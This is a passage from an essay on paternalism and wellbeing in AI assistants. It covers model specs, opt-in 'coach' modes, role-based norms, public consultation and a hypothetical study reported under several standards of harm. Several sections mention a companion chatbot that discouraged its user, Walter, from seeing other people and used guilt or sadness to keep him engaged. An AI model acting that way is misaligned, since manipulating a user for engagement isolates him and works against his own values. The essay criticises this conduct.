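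Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new Spec's passage on paternalism, in which OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what a user "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If the user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

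Under this rule, a user's idealized preferences guide what the model brings up, and her actual choice determines what it does. This is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism. The rule doesn't specify how often the model should raise a point or when a choice is voluntary enough to follow. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on hard cases. The angry email is an easy case of this kind, because few people would resent being asked to pause before sending it.

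Walter's evenings are a harder case. Suppose he asks for a film every night for a year. A model following OpenAI's text could mention the choir once and then help him pick a film, and it would have little reason to bring up the choir again unless something changed. Anthropic's reference to long-term flourishing gives Claude more reason to return to the subject, though doing so every week would surely be paternalistic. Neither text specifies how often a model should raise it. Walter's app may also be a companion that a third company built on one of these models. Anthropic tells Claude to respect such a company's "reasonable product decisions", so what happens on his evenings may depend on how broadly that phrase is interpreted.

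### Contesting a company's rules

Publishing the rules makes them easier to criticise, and users can change some of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can alter, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with its balance. But a user who thinks a firm limit is wrong for her cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. She may not even know whether a rule was the problem, since OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

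A user can switch to another company, which is a real check on the developer when the products differ and she isn't attached to the one she has. The protests over GPT-4o show how hard it can be to leave a product she is attached to.

A company has some claim to decide. It has to choose defaults before anyone uses the product, and it can study patterns across millions of conversations that no single user sees. It can also write separate rules for people who are less able to judge for themselves. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Age is a fairly clear category, but an adult who is losing touch with reality looks much like any other adult when she signs up. The company has to judge from her conversations whether she can still choose well, and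 it will sometimes be wrong.

Critics also object to the values themselves. A critique in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes the constitution's values as those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, with the independent individual at the centre. A chatbot that keeps asking a daughter what *she* wants is not neutral in a family that makes big decisions together. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The terms would then have a source outside the company that governments with very different traditions have accepted. This would help most with serious wrongs and much less with everyday choices, such as whether a widower should spend his Tuesdays singing.

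### Modes that users choose

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained for the user's long-term wellbeing. They argue that today's models treat whatever a user approves of at the end of a turn as a success. The user would also pick a role for the model. A *concierge* does what she asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with her, and a *coach* challenges her when it matters. When the model pushes back, it would briefly explain why, using her stated goals or the relevant evidence. She could then override it, change the goal or switch modes.

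One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a perfectly good reply the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and a method that grades one reply at a time will never penalise it. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to train for the longer term:

1. Grade single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. This is the cheapest method, but researchers would have to check that the features predict outcomes people care about.
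2. Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward.
3. Follow people up and compare whole conversations, favoring those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. This costs the most.

The coach would also watch for patterns such as lost sleep, growing distress or growing certainty based on weak evidence. If it noticed one, it could slow down, point it out and ask whether the user wants a different mode, before suggesting outside help.

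A user can contest this arrangement much more easily than a company's general rules. If Walter chose a coach and it told him he had turned down three invitations in a month after saying he wanted to see more people, he could see what the criticism was based on. He could dispute the count, say that he had changed his mind, or turn the coach off.

Anderson and colleagues concede that choosing a mode "does not remove all paternalism", because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want these audited too. If a tenth of users turn on the coach, the other nine tenths keep the company's default. Calling one mode "wellbeing" also suggests that the others are bad for users. Calling the same mode "candid" would probably attract different people.

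Choosing a coach also doesn't settle which goals the coach should serve. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring wellbeing with established questionnaires, including one based on Seligman's five goods, along with outcomes specific to the decision. Walter may have agreed to have someone challenge him without agreeing that relationships and accomplishment should count towards his score. The company could fix much of this by showing him the list and letting him remove items before he starts.

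The override is also a problem because Walter might turn on the coach on Sunday, when he is full of plans, and turn it off on Tuesday from his armchair. If he can do that with one tap, the coach works only while he feels like listening, but if he can't, the company is holding him to a decision he no longer endorses. He could choose how long the coach takes to turn off, say an hour, so that the restriction is at least his own.

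An opt-in coach is least useful to the users in the most danger. A woman who believes strangers are watching her is unlikely to ask for a coach that will doubt it. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a therapist who questions a client's story and a parent who doesn't say yes every time a child asks for candy. The client has agreed to be questioned, but a parent's authority over a small child doesn't depend on the child's agreement. Adults who never turn on the coach haven't agreed to be questioned, so protecting them still depends on the company's general safeguards.

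### Wellbeing as the person sees it

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue that governments should promote wellbeing as the people concerned conceive it, whichever philosophical theory of wellbeing is true. A policy should aim at pleasure for people who think a good life is a pleasant one, and at excellence for people who think it consists in excellence. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. It is a principle about how any institution that has to promote other people's wellbeing should treat them, so an official can accept it while privately believing in an objective list of what makes a life good. Haybron and Tiberius ground the principle in respect, because even an official who is right about what makes a life good isn't entitled to run other people's lives by that view.

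Haybron and Tiberius argue that officials should be guided by a person's values about her own welfare, not by whatever she happens to want. If a user named Walter believes that friendship is a large part of a good life but stays in because his armchair is comfortable, a chatbot that keeps him there works against his own idea of what is good for him. The chatbot would not be working against that idea if he thought quiet evenings were as good as life gets at his age.

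The principle may suit chatbots even better than governments, because a chatbot could use a different standard for each user, while a pension system or a school timetable has to apply one rule to millions of people with different ideas of the good life. Opt-in modes require the user's permission to pursue their wellbeing but leave open whose idea of wellbeing applies, and under this principle it would be the user's.

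But the chatbot would have to know what each user values. Asking takes time, and many people have no worked-out view. Inferring their values from months of conversation means collecting and interpreting intimate information, and a company could take "I value friendship" to mean whatever suited its product. The chatbot may also have shaped those values in earlier conversations. As the case of the woman with anorexia shows, even this principle needs an exception for people whose illness has taken over their judgement, and somebody has to decide when that has happened.

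### Norms for a role

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would give up the idea that an assistant's job is to satisfy its user's preferences. One of their reasons is how developers learn what people prefer. Many systems assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually, though not always, pick what they value more. In the standard model, the probability of a choice *c* follows

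P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × U(*c*))

where U(*c*) is the expected value of that choice to the person and β measures how reliably he picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he almost never errs.

Suppose Walter chooses the chatbot over the choir on nine evenings out of ten. The ratio of the two probabilities is 9, so β times the difference in value must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, he values the chatbot more by 2.2 units. If β is 0.5, he values it more by 4.4. If β is −1, so that he tends to act against his own preferences, he values the *choir* more by 2.2. All three values of β fit his behaviour perfectly, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Developers normally assume that β is positive, which is sensible. Tan and colleagues add that people often construct preferences out of deeper values as they go, and that these preferences change over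 time and across contexts. It is then unclear what satisfying them would mean.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than the preferences of its users or developers. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. Human roles already work this way. A doctor who sees that a patient drinks too much should bring it up, but a waiter serving the same man wine with dinner should not, and neither has to work out which life would be best for him. Similarly, a spell-checking tool could have no reason to comment on the marriage described in a letter, while a tool that people consult about their marriages could have a duty to mention the other spouse's side.

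For companion chatbots, a group of users, former users, relatives and companies might agree on rules like these:

- A companion may speak affectionately if the user has chosen that style.
- It may not use guilt or sadness to keep someone from seeing other people.
- It must answer truthfully if a user asks whether the company gains from its advice.

The second rule prohibits what Walter's chatbot did but doesn't rank the choir above the film, so people who disagree about solitude could all accept it. They would find it harder to agree on whether a companion should encourage a contented user to go out, and they might well negotiate a rule that leaves the matter to the user.

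Tan and colleagues also reject adding up everyone's preferences. If 90 per cent of people want companions to push their users to socialise, the total favours a rule that the hermit has good reason to resent. Tan and colleagues prefer agreement-based methods, which require a rule to be acceptable to people with different values. These methods protect minorities better than a vote does. But if every objection counts, one objector can block a change that everyone else would welcome, as under the unanimity rule for a person's possible selves, so somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable.

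Existing exercises in public input fall well short of negotiation. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, nearly 81,000 Claude users told the company how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear, in a study published in March 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* says the study covered 159 countries and that many people wanted more time for life outside work. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot in which more than 1,000 users gave OpenAI feedback while it was testing how well its models followed an earlier Model Spec.

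Consulting this many people can reveal concerns that a small team would miss, but their hopes and fears don't translate directly into rules. A person who wants more time with her mother may not want a chatbot to remind her of it. Anthropic's participants were also all Claude users, which leaves out people who avoid AI and people it affects indirectly, such as the neighbour who invited Walter. And the company decides what to do with the answers in a consultation, so participants can't refuse its decision as they could in a negotiation.

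Legislatures come closest to negotiating binding rules, though they move slowly and mostly address severe harm. Any smaller body would have to decide who sits on it. Companies and organised campaigners have the time and knowledge to take part, but a lonely man who is happy with his chatbot probably wouldn't volunteer. Children and people in a crisis would need representatives, who would bring their own views of what is good for those people.

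### One study under several standards

Researchers have less power over users than developers do, but developers can turn a researcher's definition of harm into a training target. The simplest safeguard is for researchers to name their standard before they collect data, explain why they chose it, and repeat the standard wherever they state their conclusion. If they write "the chatbot reduced contact with friends, which we count as a harm" instead of "the chatbot harmed its users", readers can accept the finding even if they disagree that it is a harm.

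They can also report the same results under several standards. In a hypothetical study, researchers give 600 adults a companion chatbot for six months. Half get a version that discourages plans with other people, as Walter's did, and half get a version that doesn't.

| Standard | Measure | Discouraging version | Other version | Did the discouraging version harm users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Still using the app | 70% | 55% | No |
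| User's verdict before debriefing | Say the app left them better off | 74% | 66% | No |
| User's verdict after debriefing | Say the app left them better off | 41% | 64% | Yes |
| Loneliness scale | Average score, 1–4 | 2.11 | 2.12 | No |
| List that includes friendship | Friends seen in the past week | 2.1 | 2.9 | Yes |
| User's goals, stated beforehand | Saw fewer friends than they had wanted to | 48% | 31% | Yes |

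The claim that the discouraging version harmed its users is true by three of these standards and false by the other three. A narrower conclusion, that it left more people with less company than they had wanted, relies only on the last row and doesn't assume that friendship is good for people who don't want it. The two rows on the users' own verdict show that approval of the discouraging version fell sharply once people learned how it worked, while approval of the other version hardly changed.

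Counting the rows would be misleading because the last two overlap, and a researcher who added phone calls and family visits could turn a three–three tie into a five–three majority without learning anything new about which standard is right. Adding measures also raises the chance of a false positive. If a chatbot had no effect and each of six independent tests had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Researchers should therefore say in advance which standard their main conclusion will use, correct for the number of tests, and report results under the other standards to show how far the conclusion depends on that choice.

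The people under study can contribute most by helping to choose the standards. Someone who has used a companion chatbot for years might ask the researchers to measure what happens when the company changes it, and a user's daughter might ask them to measure whether her father still phones. Researchers can pay a small panel to review the measures before the trial and publish its objections next to the results. The panel should include people who have given up companion chatbots as well as current users, because a panel of only current users would leave out many people who decided that the chatbot was bad for them.
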